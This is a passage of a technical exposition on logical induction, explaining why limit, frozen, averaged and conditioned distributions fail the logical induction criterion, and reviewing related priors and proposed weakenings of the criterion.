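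To exploit a coherent fixed distribution, an efficient trader must therefore keep finding cheaper and cheaper sentences that the deductive process has not yet refuted. Such sentences always exist in PA. In Presburger arithmetic, traders can find them only if the process is slow enough to leave false sentences unrefuted when traders write them. Suppose we add ten fair coins to Presburger arithmetic and let the process publish every theorem of up to 2ⁿ characters on day n. Then some fixed table cannot be exploited, because from some day on every unrefuted sentence that a trader can write costs at least 1/1,024 of a dollar. If we add infinitely many coins instead, every fixed table can be exploited, however fast the process is.

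## The distribution on which a logical inductor converges

A logical inductor's price for any given sentence settles down as the days go by. The *limit distribution*, P∞, consists of the prices on which it settles:

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n → ∞.

For PA, the limiting distribution prices every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0, so a trader cannot profit by betting on decidable sentences. It also gives every undecidable sentence a positive price, so a trader cannot get shares in one for free. A trader can still exploit the distribution if its prices are used unchanged every day.

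Different logical inductors can converge on different distributions. Every logical inductor is a program, so there are only countably many of these limits, as noted in a reply to Sam Eisenstat's comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*. Garrabrant and colleagues proved all the theorems below, which hold for every such limit.

### Why prices converge

Suppose the price of φ keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader can buy a share whenever the price is below 40 and sell it when the price is next above 60. Each sale makes at least 20 cents in cash, so the profit is the same in every plausible world, whether or not the theory settles φ. If a price never converged, some pair of thresholds like this would exist, and a trader using them would exploit the market.

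The full proof also has to limit the trader's holdings. If the trader bought a share on every day with a low price, it might buy 10 shares before the first chance to sell, then 100 before the second, then 1,000. Every batch would make a profit, but the trader's worst plausible loss would grow without limit. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share. It also responds continuously to prices by buying only part of what it lacks when the price is only slightly low. If it holds 0.6 of a share and the price is halfway between the price at which it starts buying and the price at which it buys all it lacks, it buys another 0.2.

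### A mixture of completions

Once prices converge, the Dutch book against bad addition shows that the limit is coherent. Suppose φ and ψ exclude each other, but the limit price of "φ or ψ" is 10 cents below the sum of the limit prices of φ and ψ. From some day on, the gap is at least 9 cents and the deductive process has published enough to show that φ and ψ can't both be true. A trader that starts on that day makes at least 9 cents a day in every plausible world. There is no general method for finding the day, but the criterion rules out every efficient trader, including one whose program contains the right starting date.

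By Gaifman's theorem, P∞ is then a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the whole theory. For a theory like PA, each such world is a *completion*, which makes every sentence in the language either true or false without contradicting the axioms. One completion of PA contains exactly the truths about the ordinary whole numbers, and others contain the false sentence "PA is inconsistent". *Inductive Coherence* describes a coherent distribution as a weighted mixture of all these completions. P∞(φ) is the total weight of the completions in which φ is true.

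### No certainty without proof

By the *non-dogmatism* theorem, P∞(φ) is above 0 unless the theory refutes φ, and below 1 unless the theory proves φ. The proof uses a trader that starts with a dollar. It buys one share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25, a third below 12.5, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would end up with infinitely many shares for at most $1 in total. Since the theory never refutes φ, there would always be a plausible world in which every share is worth a dollar. Selling shares in the same way shows that the price of an unprovable sentence can't go to $1.

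This guarantee applies only to the limit. On any given day, Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives probability zero to all but finitely many sentences, including many that it will later give a higher probability.

Positive prices for single sentences do not guarantee a positive probability for a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC set theory. Suppose a reasoner starts from pure logic, with a symbol for "is a member of" but no axioms about it, and treats the axioms of ZFC as independent tosses of a fair coin. Each axiom then has a probability of 1/2, but the probability that the first 20 are all true is less than one in a million, and the probability that all of them are true is zero.

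A second theorem, *uniform non-dogmatism*, shows that P∞ does better. Take any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can list, and suppose that they are consistent with the theory and with each other. Then there is some ε > 0 such that

P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n.

If ZFC is consistent and φₙ says that the first n axioms of ZFC are all true, then P∞ gives a probability of at least ε to all of ZFC at once.

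A small change to the previous trader shows why. It now buys its kth share when it finds any sentence on the list that costs less than 2⁻ᵏ dollars. If the limit prices on the list came arbitrarily close to zero, the trader would again get infinitely many shares for at most $1. The shares would be in different sentences, but these sentences are consistent with each other, so some world that stays plausible makes them all true. The program that lists the sentences can be very slow, because the trader can run it for a few more steps each day while it keeps checking the prices of the sentences already listed. But without such a program, the trader could not determine which sentences to buy.

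### Simple sentences cost more

The *Occam bounds* say how far from zero the limit prices stay. Let κ(φ) be the complexity of φ, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^−κ(φ)

for every φ that the theory does not refute. For every φ that it does not prove, P∞(φ) is at most 1 minus the same amount. For example, a fair coin gives "the first million tosses are all heads" a probability of 2^−1,000,000. A short program can print this sentence, because it only needs to specify the number of tosses and the instruction to repeat "heads". If the program has 100 bits, P∞ gives the sentence at least C × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is still tiny but incomparably larger.

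The proof uses a family of traders. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of any sentence φ that costs less than 2^−κ(φ)/(k + 1) dollars. It therefore spends at most 2^−κ(φ) dollars on each sentence, and under the precise definition of κ these amounts add up to at most $1. If no constant C worked, then for every k some unrefuted sentence would be cheap enough for trader k to buy all k + 1 shares. This would put the trader at least k dollars ahead in a plausible world.

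None of these traders necessarily exploits the market, because the gains of each may have a limit. But a single trader can copy half of each order from trader 2, a quarter of each order from trader 8, an eighth of each order from trader 24, and so on. It risks at most $0.50 on the first, $0.25 on the second, $0.125 on the third, and so on, which adds up to at most $1. It can gain $1 from the first, $2 from the second, $3 from the third, and so on, so its possible gains have no limit. This trader would exploit the market, so the constant C must exist.

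### Comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

The coin-toss symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … allow a direct comparison between P∞ and the *universal semimeasure* M, the central object of Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Suppose a universal computer runs a program whose bits come from tosses of a fair coin. For a finite string σ of 0s and 1s, M(σ) is the probability that the computer's output begins with σ. A short program is more likely to come up than a long one, so M gives more probability to strings with simple patterns. M is called a semimeasure because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of σ0 and σ1 can add up to less than M(σ). Up to a constant factor, M gives every string at least as much probability as any computable predictor does.

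Let P∞(σ) be the limit price of the sentence "the tosses begin with σ", with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ *dominates* M, which means that there is a constant C > 0 with

P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ) for every σ.

The proof again uses a family of traders with a dollar each. Trader k looks for strings whose price is less than 1/(2k + 2) of their weight under M. Each dollar it spends buys shares that pay more than 2k + 2 dollars on average, with outputs weighted by M. If P∞ did not dominate M, trader k could keep buying until the average payout was at least k + 1 dollars. Some sequence of tosses must then pay at least that much, leaving the trader at least k dollars ahead on that sequence. Combining the traders as before gives a single trader that exploits the market.

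P∞ can learn from experience about things the theory doesn't settle. By uniform non-dogmatism, the probability it assigns to "the first n tosses are all heads" never falls below some fixed ε > 0. This probability falls as n grows but has to level off, so the ratio of each probability to the one before it approaches 1. After a long enough run of heads, P∞ therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to the next toss being heads, while the fair coin distribution still assigns 50%.

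M does not dominate P∞ in return. To see why, we number all computer programs that take no input and consider the infinite strings in which bit i is 1 if program i stops and prints 1, and 0 if it stops and prints 0. The other bits can be either. A program can list these requirements on the bits by running all the programs side by side and noting which ones stop, so by uniform non-dogmatism P∞ gives a positive probability to meeting all of them.

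Under M, the same set of strings has probability zero. No program can compute any string in the set, because the programs that print 1 and those that print 0 are recursively inseparable, like the theorems and refutable sentences of PA. Suppose the set had weight r > 0 under M. Then some finite collection of beginnings would cover the set and have total weight at most 1.2r. To find bit i, a program would search for longer strings with these beginnings until it had found strings with total weight 0.8r, then take the majority value of bit i among them by weight. If the majority were wrong, at least 0.4r would lie on strings outside the set, but at most 0.2r can. The majority would therefore always be right, so the program would compute a string in the set, which is impossible.

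For the same reason, M gives probability zero to the set of completions of PA, written as infinite strings of truth values, while P∞ for pure logic gives it a positive probability. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that conditioning M on one more axiom of PA each day can't produce sensible beliefs about arithmetic, because the probability of the axioms so far would shrink to zero.

### Posting the limit prices every day

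Suppose someone posts the prices P∞(φ) every day from the start. These prices never change, so the buy-and-resell trader exploits them just as it exploits the fair coin. At level m of the tree of coin tosses, the trader needs only one string that costs at most 2⁻ᵐ dollars, and such a string always exists.

The Occam bounds don't prevent this. A program can print any string of m bits by containing it, which takes only slightly more than m bits. The bounds therefore rule out prices far below 2⁻ᵐ, but the trader doesn't need prices that low.

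Uniform non-dogmatism seems harder to reconcile with the result, but the two are compatible because it applies only to sentences that a program can list. Some path through the tree has prices that at least halve at every level, and all the sentences on it are consistent with the theory and with each other. Their prices fall to zero, which uniform non-dogmatism would rule out if a program could list them, so no program can. In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, Diffractor makes this point and adds that the world where the trader's gains are unlimited has no finite description. That goes slightly too far, because "always take the cheaper continuation, and heads if there is a tie" is a finite description of such a path. No program can follow it, though, because doing so requires comparing limit prices exactly.

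On any path that a program can list, such as all heads, alternating heads and tails, or the binary digits of π, the trader's gains are bounded. For example, if the prices on the path never fall below a tenth of a cent, a dollar never buys more than 1,000 shares, and the trader is never more than $999 ahead on that path.

The limit distribution would still fail the test if we counted only these paths, because the trader's net worth on them has no upper bound. There are infinitely many such paths, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so among any 1,000 of them, at least one has a probability of 1/1,000 or less. On that path, the peaks of the trader's net worth come arbitrarily close to $999 or go beyond it. Among any million paths, there is likewise one on which the peaks come arbitrarily close to $999,999 or go beyond it. Uniform non-dogmatism does not bound the net worth, because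 each list has its own ε and no ε works for all lists.

### Why the limit fails when the market succeeds

A program can approximate P∞(φ) by running the logical inductor and printing Pₙ(φ) for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. These values converge to P∞(φ), but there is no general way to tell how close they are. Mathematicians call such a quantity *limit-computable*.

The universal semimeasure is easier to approximate, because a program can run more and more programs for longer and longer and add up the weights of those that print σ. Its estimate of M(σ) never falls. P∞ for PA cannot be approximated from below in this way. If it could, a program could compute rising estimates for both φ and "not φ". The two prices add up to $1, so an estimate of 30 cents for "not φ" would show that φ costs at most 70 cents. The upper and lower bounds on the price of φ would eventually get as close as desired, so the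 program could compute every limit price to within a cent. It could then separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

The daily prices converge to P∞ on every sentence, yet P∞ fails the betting test that the sequence of prices passes. A limit often lacks a property that the sequence has. For example, 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … are all fractions, but their limit, √2, is not. The betting test depends on the whole history of prices, while convergence concerns one sentence at a time. On any day, some sentences still have prices far from their limits. The buy-and-resell trader takes up a new sentence every day, so it keeps trading in sentences whose prices the market is still revising. Because of these revisions, its resale losses keep growing, even though the price of each sentence eventually settles. If P∞ replaces the daily prices, the trader no longer has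 these losses because prices are never revised.

### Universal claims

P∞ also lacks *Gaifman inductivity*, a property that many people would want in an ideal set of beliefs. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner should become certain of a true universal claim as the instances it has seen approach all instances.

One test case is the consistency of PA, the claim that no proof from its axioms, of any length, ends in a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it can verify this for each length separately by checking the finitely many proofs of that length. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's price on day n for "no proof of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" approaches $1. But PA cannot prove the general claim, so by non-dogmatism the limit price of "PA is consistent" is strictly between $0 and $1. The rest of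 the probability belongs to completions of PA in which a contradiction has a "proof" of *non-standard* length, meaning a length larger than every ordinary whole number. The deductive process never publishes anything that rules out these completions.

No other choice of program could avoid the problem entirely. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) gives a strict version of Gaifman's condition for a language that includes statements about functions. The probability that two functions are equal must be the greatest lower bound of the probabilities that they agree on finite sets of inputs. Mercier and colleagues prove that, for arithmetic, the corresponding condition on all universal claims leaves only one coherent distribution, which gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0. No market can converge on that distribution. If one did, a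 sentence would be true exactly when its price stayed above 50 cents from some day on. A formula of arithmetic can express this, because a program computes the prices, so the formula would define truth in arithmetic, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem.

A milder demand is certainty only about true Π₁ sentences. These are universal claims whose instances a program can check one by one, such as Goldbach's conjecture or the consistency of PA. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this demand at a workshop in July 2013, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced their result, which concerns Π₂ sentences. These say that for every x there is some y such that a checkable relation holds between them. One example is the twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number x there is a pair of primes that differ by 2.

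Suppose that a program's probabilities converge, that the limits satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, and that every true Π₁ sentence gets a limit of 1. Sawin and Demski prove that some short true Π₂ sentences then get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. Their shortness matters because every coherent distribution must give low probabilities to some long sentences, such as those deep in the tree of coin tosses.

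Garrabrant and colleagues take this to mean that no program can approximate beliefs that are non-dogmatic, Gaifman inductive and coherent even in a weak sense. A logical inductor is non-dogmatic and coherent in the limit, so it cannot be Gaifman inductive. Its limit price for the consistency of PA can lie strictly between 0 and 1, but the Occam bounds keep its limit price for every true sentence φ, including every true Π₂ sentence, at or above C × 2^−κ(φ).

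## Beliefs that are frozen, averaged or conditioned

No program can compute the limit prices, so a more practical way to get fixed beliefs from a logical inductor is to run it until some late day N and then repeat that day's prices forever. This frozen market fails the betting test for PA, however large N is.

The failure follows from a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *closure under finite perturbations*. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. From day N on, the frozen market has the same prices as a market that used day N's prices from the start. That second market is a computable fixed table, and no such table is a logical inductor over PA.

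To prove the theorem, suppose that a trader exploits one of the two markets. Its orders may always depend on old prices; for example, it may buy a number of shares each day equal to the price of φ on day 1. In the other market, where that price was different, all its orders could change. We therefore edit its program to use stored copies of the old prices from the market it exploits, so that it places the same orders in both markets. Its results then differ only on the finitely many days when the prices differ. The total difference is a fixed sum, which cannot make its losses unlimited or put a limit on its gains.

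The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues allows an even simpler trade. On any given day it prices all but finitely many sentences at zero. If its prices are frozen on day N, a trader can pick a theorem that costs nothing that day, such as "k = k" for a large enough k, and take one free share of it every day from then on. The trader risks nothing, and once the deductive process has proved the theorem, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world.

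Copying new proofs into the frozen list would stop this trade, but a trader could still exploit the market. Suppose that after day N the reasoner raises each published theorem to $1, lowers each refuted sentence to zero, and leaves all other prices alone. The process never settles the coin tosses b₁, b₂, b₃, …, so all but finitely many sentences in the tree of tosses stay priced at zero forever, and a trader can collect shares of one of them for free.

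### Absurd for any finite time

The same theorem allows a logical inductor to have terrible beliefs as long as they don't last. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if someone set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor. A trader could make money that day, but only a finite amount. The same is true if the market prices everything at zero for its first 10¹⁰⁰ days.

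This breaks *Cromwell's rule*, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything that logic does not settle, because Bayes' theorem can never move a belief away from either. A logical inductor can recover from a mistaken 0 or 1 because it does not compute its next prices by Bayes' theorem. It may be wrongly certain for a while that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but it cannot stay certain.

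### Two days are too long

A market that revises its prices forever but keeps each new list for two days also fails to be a logical inductor. This case lies between a single bad day and a permanent freeze.

The buy-and-resell trader can adapt to this market by buying on the first day of each price list and selling on the second at the same price. The trader never loses money on a resale, so it exploits the market if the prices it pays get arbitrarily low.

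If those prices never fall below some minimum, a trader can instead exploit the market by selling one share of each sentence on the same days and never buying it back. The same argument showed why a logical inductor must cause unlimited resale losses.

The same argument works if the prices repeat on any infinite set of days that an efficient trader can predict, not just every second day. A logical inductor over PA therefore cannot keep returning to the same prices on a regular schedule, even if it revises all of them in between.

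### Averaging two logical inductors

Sam Eisenstat asked whether a weighted average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor. Averages preserve many good properties. For example, the average of two coherent distributions is coherent. Scott Garrabrant nevertheless found a counterexample, which he published in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.)

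Let P be any logical inductor over PA, and let χₙ be the self-referential sentence "the price of χₙ in P on day n is below 50 cents". As with the similar sentences in earlier sections, P's price for χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows, and no efficient trader can tell in time whether it will be slightly above or below.

Garrabrant then builds another market, R, with the usual algorithm but stronger traders. If computing P's price for χₙ takes f(n) steps, R's traders may use any amount of time that is polynomial in f(n). These traders include all the efficient ones, so R is also a logical inductor. They also have enough time to run P and find out whether χₙ is true. If R's price for χₙ did not approach the correct value, $1 if χₙ is true and $0 if it is false, one of these traders would exploit R.

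The average of the two markets then behaves as follows when n is large:

| | χₙ is true | χₙ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Price in P | about 50 cents | about 50 cents |
| Price in R | about $1 | about $0 |
| Average price | about 75 cents | about 25 cents |
| Trader's order | buys one share | sells one share |
| Trader's gain | about 25 cents | about 25 cents |

An efficient trader cannot work out whether χₙ is true, but it can read the answer from the average price. It orders 4p − 2 shares at price p, so it buys one share at 75 cents and sells one at 25 cents. It bets again only after the deductive process has settled χₙ. Apart from a finite number of early mistakes, it gains about 25 cents each time, so it exploits the average.

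The average is also badly calibrated. From some day on, every χₙ that it prices between 70 and 80 cents is true, whereas the calibration theorem would require between 70% and 80% of them to be true. Giving R less weight does not help. If R contributes only 1%, the prices approach 50.5 cents for true χₙ and 49.5 cents for false ones, so the trader can still tell them apart and gains 49.5 cents a share.

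The average of two logical inductors is still a logical inductor if the two differ on only finitely many days, because the average then differs from each of them on only finitely many days. Garrabrant's example depends on one market being much stronger than the other, and a commenter on the post asks whether averages would be logical inductors if the traders in each market could also see the other market's prices.

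The counterexample doesn't show whether the average of two limit distributions is itself the limit of some logical inductor, because P and R both eventually price every χₙ correctly. Only countably many limits exist, so most of the uncountably many weighted averages of two different limits cannot be limits themselves. A later reply to the post leaves open the case of computable weights.

### Conditioning a fixed prior

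A Bayesian reasoner revises beliefs without ever changing the distribution it started from, which is called the *prior*. If Q is the prior and D is what the reasoner has learned, the new probability of φ is

Q(φ | D) = Q(φ and D) / Q(D).

Suppose Q gives ψ a probability of 40% and "φ and ψ" a probability of 30%. When the deductive process publishes ψ, conditioning on it gives φ a probability of 30/40, or 75%. A reasoner could condition Q every day on D, the conjunction of everything published so far. Its probabilities would change, so the theorem about fixed distributions would not rule it out directly.

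The prior cannot already be coherent for PA, because it would then give every theorem probability 1. Conditioning on theorems would change nothing, and the reasoner's prices would be a fixed distribution.

A prior that is ignorant of arithmetic might treat the coin tosses b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on as independent of everything the process publishes, which seems sensible because PA has no axioms about the tosses. Independence means that Q(σ | D) = Q(σ) for every sentence σ in the tree of tosses, so the prices on the tree never change. The buy-and-resell trader needs only one such unchanging tree to exploit the prior. To pass, a prior would have to treat proofs about numbers as evidence about unrelated coin tosses.

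Even that isn't enough if the deductive process regularly pauses. Suppose it outputs new theorems only on odd days. On even days the reasoner has nothing new to condition on, so it posts each price list for two days in a row and fails as before, whatever its fixed prior. A logical inductor exists for this process too, but it has to keep revising its prices on days without new theorems.

### Shrinking probabilities

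Solomonoff's universal semimeasure M is a poor prior for arithmetic. The probability it gives to the first n axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) shrinks to zero as n grows, so probabilities conditioned on those axioms "may misbehave", as Garrabrant and colleagues put it.

Beliefs conditioned on a growing list of axioms may never settle. Let Aₙ be the conjunction of the first n axioms. The probability of φ given Aₙ is Q(φ and Aₙ) divided by Q(Aₙ). Neither quantity can rise as n grows, so both converge. Their ratio also converges if Q(Aₙ) stays above some positive number, but it can oscillate forever if Q(Aₙ) goes to zero.

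*All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018) shows how bad this can be for a computable prior. Someone who chooses the order in which the reasoner learns theorems can push its probability for many sentences up and down as often as they like, while telling it only true things. For example, suppose that the reasoner gives A a probability of 50%, and thinks that B₁ and B₂ each have an independent 40% chance of being true if A is true. It thinks the same of C₁ and C₂ if A is false. A proof of "A implies B₁" then rules out the cases in which A is true and B₁ is false, and so on:

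| Theorem learned | Weight of A | Weight of "not A" | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A implies B₁ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% |
| A implies B₂ | 0.08 | 0.5 | 14% |
| not A implies C₁ | 0.08 | 0.2 | 29% |
| not A implies C₂ | 0.08 | 0.08 | 50% |

After four theorems the probability of A is back where it started, but only 16% of the original weight is left. Endless swings of this size are therefore possible only if the prior gives probability zero to all the theorems together. Every computable prior gives the theorems of PA probability zero together, because M does and M dominates every computable predictor. If a deductive process published theorems in such an order, a trader could exploit the reasoner by buying A when its price was low and selling it when its price was high.

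### Conditioning a logical inductor

Conditioning a logical inductor yields another logical inductor if the underlying prices continue to be updated. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if P is a logical inductor, then the market whose price for φ on day n is Pₙ(φ | ψ) is also one, relative to the theory with ψ added as an axiom. The reasoner may also condition on a growing list, with ψ₁ on day 1, "ψ₁ and ψ₂" on day 2, and so on, if an efficient program can generate the list.

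The proof turns any trader that exploits the conditional market into one that exploits P. If ψ costs 40 cents in P and "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents, then φ costs 75 cents in the conditional market. When the original trader buys a share of φ there, the new trader buys a share of "φ and ψ" in P for 30 cents and sells three-quarters of a share of ψ, also for 30 cents.

| World | Share of "φ and ψ" | Three-quarters of ψ, sold | Total |
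|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | $1 | −75 cents | +25 cents |
| only ψ true | $0 | −75 cents | −75 cents |
| ψ false | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The copy gains or loses exactly what the original would in worlds where ψ is true, and its trades are worth nothing in worlds where ψ is false. If the list grows, a world may agree with it until ψₖ is added on day k, and make ψₖ false. The copy's trades from day k on are worth nothing in that world, so its net worth stays at a level that the original's limited losses already allow.

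The copy has to divide by the price of the list so far, which traders may do only if that price stays above some positive number. Uniform non-dogmatism guarantees this from some day on, and closure under finite perturbations handles the earlier days. Prices can also be inconsistent early on. If the market gives "φ and ψ" 12% on day 17 but ψ only 1%, the formula yields 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 100%.

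Conditioning a logical inductor for pure logic on PA's axioms therefore gives a logical inductor for PA. Conditioning the original inductor's limit distribution instead would not work for every deductive process. The limit distribution gives a positive probability to all of PA's axioms being true together, but it is a fixed prior, so it fails when the process regularly pauses.

### Priors designed for logic

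Several researchers have built priors specifically for logical sentences. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) starts from two faults in the universal semimeasure. The semimeasure ignores what the bits mean, so it still gives some probability to "not A" after updating on A. It also relies on programs that print bits in order, but the theorems of a theory are not generated in that order.

Demski's prior is instead defined by building a random theory. A simple grammar generates random sentences, with short ones more likely than long ones. The process runs forever, keeping each new sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. Demski proves that these probabilities are coherent for pure logic. A provable sentence never contradicts the sentences already kept, so the process is certain to keep it eventually,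 and it never keeps a refutable one.

No program can carry out the process exactly, because no general method can tell whether a sentence contradicts the others. Demski's approximation builds random theories one after another, stopping each when it contains A or "not A", and searches longer for contradictions with each new theory. Undetected contradictions become rare, and the proportion of theories that contain A converges to A's prior probability.

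The paper predates the logical induction criterion by four years. Like any other fixed distribution for PA, the prior fails the criterion if it is posted unchanged every day. If it is conditioned on theorems as they are published, it still fails when the process that publishes them pauses regularly. It also fails when the grammar treats heads and tails alike and the published theorems never mention the tosses, because the tosses are then fair and independent of those theorems under the prior.

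*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes a variant by Benja Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant that samples computer programs that print sentences. The variant has trouble learning from experience because a program that makes predictions can be wrong and get eliminated, while one that has made none keeps all its weight. Untested programs can therefore outweigh those with a good record. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* makes this argument and says a similar one should apply to the original prior, but does not work it out.

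In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Marcus Hutter and colleagues ask for more than Demski does, including growing confidence in universal claims as their instances are confirmed. They prove that priors with all these properties exist and construct them explicitly. But Sawin and Demski's result means that no program can even approximate such a prior, so no market can converge on it. Posting its probabilities every day, or conditioning it on the theorems produced by a process that regularly pauses, fails just as it does for any fixed prior.

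*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents a prior, later found by Sam Eisenstat, that withstands a hostile choice of theorems. The construction draws sentences one at a time from a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability, and keeps each one only if it is consistent with those already kept by the rules of "and", "or" and "not". A program can check this consistency, so it can compute the prior to any desired accuracy.

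Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the resulting list as the order in which proofs will appear. When the process publishes its tenth sentence, the reasoner conditions on that sentence being tenth on the list, not just on its being true. The probability of A is then the chance that future draws, starting from what the process has published, will settle A as true. While A is open, the next draw is A with probability at least μ(A), and "not A" with probability at least μ(not A). If both values are 1%, the probability of A stays between 1% and 99% until a proof settles it.

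The probabilities also converge to a coherent distribution if the process eventually publishes all the theorems. Sentences that are very unlikely under μ will probably not be drawn before the draws settle A, so a finite set of likelier sentences has nearly all the influence on A. Once the process has published everything it ever will about how those sentences are related, later theorems barely affect A. The limit depends only on which sentences the process publishes, not on their order.

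The protection is weak for most sentences. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that μ can give a probability of 1% or more to at most 100 sentences. For all the others, the guaranteed range is wider than 1% to 99%, so someone choosing the theorems may still be able to cause very large swings in their probabilities.

Convergence and coherence are necessary for passing the betting test, but not sufficient. Eisenstat's prior fails if the process regularly pauses, because the reasoner then has no new sentence to condition on. Some versions fail for every process that eventually publishes all of PA's theorems. Suppose that swapping heads and tails for any toss never changes a sentence's probability under μ. PA's theorems do not favour heads or tails either, and the limit depends only on μ and the published theorems, so in the limit every toss is fair and independent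 of the others. The probability that the first n tosses are all heads then falls to zero as n grows, which violates uniform non-dogmatism. These arguments leave open whether some other choice of μ passes when the process publishes something new every day.

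## Proposals to weaken the criterion

A logical inductor has to keep revising the probabilities it assigns to coin tosses that no proof will ever settle. In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, Diffractor takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strong, and splits it into two bans to find which one is responsible. Diffractor credits the split to "Sam", presumably Sam Eisenstat.

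The ban on arbitrage rules out traders who gain without limit in every plausible world. The ban on severe underpricing rules out traders who gain without limit in even one such world by buying shares of some sentence too cheaply. *Logical Induction* uses traders of the first kind to prove convergence, coherence and provability induction, and traders of the second kind, whose cheap shares pay in only some worlds, to prove non-dogmatism, the Occam bounds and the comparison with Solomonoff's predictor.

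A coherent fixed distribution never violates the ban on arbitrage. As with the single coin, a trader's net worth averages zero over the worlds when weighted by the distribution itself, so it cannot be positive in all of them. Such a distribution fails the criterion only because it violates the ban on underpricing. Diffractor suggests two ways to relax that ban, both of which change what counts as exploitation.

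Every logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion, because both changes only reduce the set of traders that count. Neither change would let a computable fixed table for PA satisfy it, because a trader that bets against one of the table's mistakes gains in all plausible worlds. The proposals matter for uncomputable distributions, such as the limit P∞, and for computable tables over weaker theories, such as one that contains only the coin tosses.

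### Ignoring unlikely worlds

Under the *measure condition*, a trader exploits the market only if its net worth has no upper limit in a set of worlds with positive total probability. The post specifies only "some appropriate measure on worlds". Its reason for the condition is that a trader may have bet everything on a single path through the tree of tosses, along which the prices fall to zero. It seems harsh to blame a reasoner for losing in a world of probability zero, particularly one that no program can list.

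However, the buy-and-resell trader does not bet everything on one path. Its peak gains against the fair coin are unbounded in every world, so the set of worlds where this happens has probability 1 under any measure, and the fair coin still fails the weakened criterion.

P∞, the distribution that prompted the proposal, does too. Solomonoff's universal semimeasure gives every string of tosses at least a fixed fraction of its fair-coin probability, and P∞ dominates the semimeasure. So for some c > 0, P∞ gives every set of toss sequences at least c times its fair-coin probability. The trader's peaks stay bounded only on paths whose prices level off above zero. Only finitely many paths can level off above any given positive price, so there are countably many such paths in total. The fair coin gives each of them probability zero, and therefore gives the whole set probability zero. The paths with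 unbounded peaks then have fair-coin probability 1, so P∞ gives them probability at least c.

If we let each fixed distribution supply its own measure, the ones that pass are the coherent distributions that put all their weight on a finite or countable set of worlds. In each of those worlds, the averaging argument bounds a trader's gains.

The simplest of these assigns probability 1 to a single completion of PA, which may contain "PA is inconsistent". The table then prices shares of "PA is consistent" at zero, but a trader's gains from them don't count, because the table assigns probability zero to the worlds where that sentence is true. With this choice of measure, the condition excludes the fair coin but admits a table that assigns probability 1 to a sentence no proof supports.

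### Gains that last

Diffractor's other idea is to ignore peaks in a trader's net worth. Under the *lasting-gains condition*, a trader exploits the market only if its net worth tends to infinity in some world, meaning that it eventually stays above any given sum. The buy-and-resell trader no longer counts as exploiting the market, because its net worth falls back to −$1 after every peak.

In ordinary gambling the distinction hardly matters. *Separations of non-monotonic randomness notions* (Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues, 2009) uses the standard definition, under which a gambler betting on the successive bits of a sequence succeeds if their capital has no upper limit, even if it keeps dropping in between. *Randomness and Differentiability* (2011) recalls a well-known result that every computable strategy has a version that succeeds on the same sequences but whose capital never falls more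 than 2 units below any earlier level. This version bets the same proportions as the original but protects its gains by moving some of them into a savings account between bets. For example, each time its betting money reaches $2, it can put $1 aside and keep betting with the other.

*Game-theoretic Brownian motion* (2008) notes a similar equivalence for bets on a path that unfolds in continuous time. It measures how likely an event is by the starting capital a gambler needs to finish with at least $1 if the event happens. The required capital is the same if the gambler only has to reach $1 at some moment.

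Unlike a gambler who has won a bet on a coin and been paid, the buy-and-resell trader has no winnings to save, because nobody ever reveals the tosses in the tree.

It could keep its shares, however, and Eisenstat uses this in a reply to the post to argue that no fixed distribution meets the lasting-gains condition either. For each n, Eisenstat's trader spends 2⁻ⁿ dollars on "φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ". If it picks the sentences so that this conjunction costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars a share, it gets at least one share each time. It spends at most $1 in total, and if all the sentences are true, every share it holds is worth a dollar.

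For the fair coin, φₙ can simply be "toss n is heads":

| Purchase | Price of the conjunction | Total spent | Net worth if every toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 25 cents | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 3 | 12.5 cents | $0.875 | $2.125 |
| 10 | about 0.1 cents | about $0.999 | about $9.00 |
| 20 | about 0.0001 cents | about $1.00 | about $19.00 |

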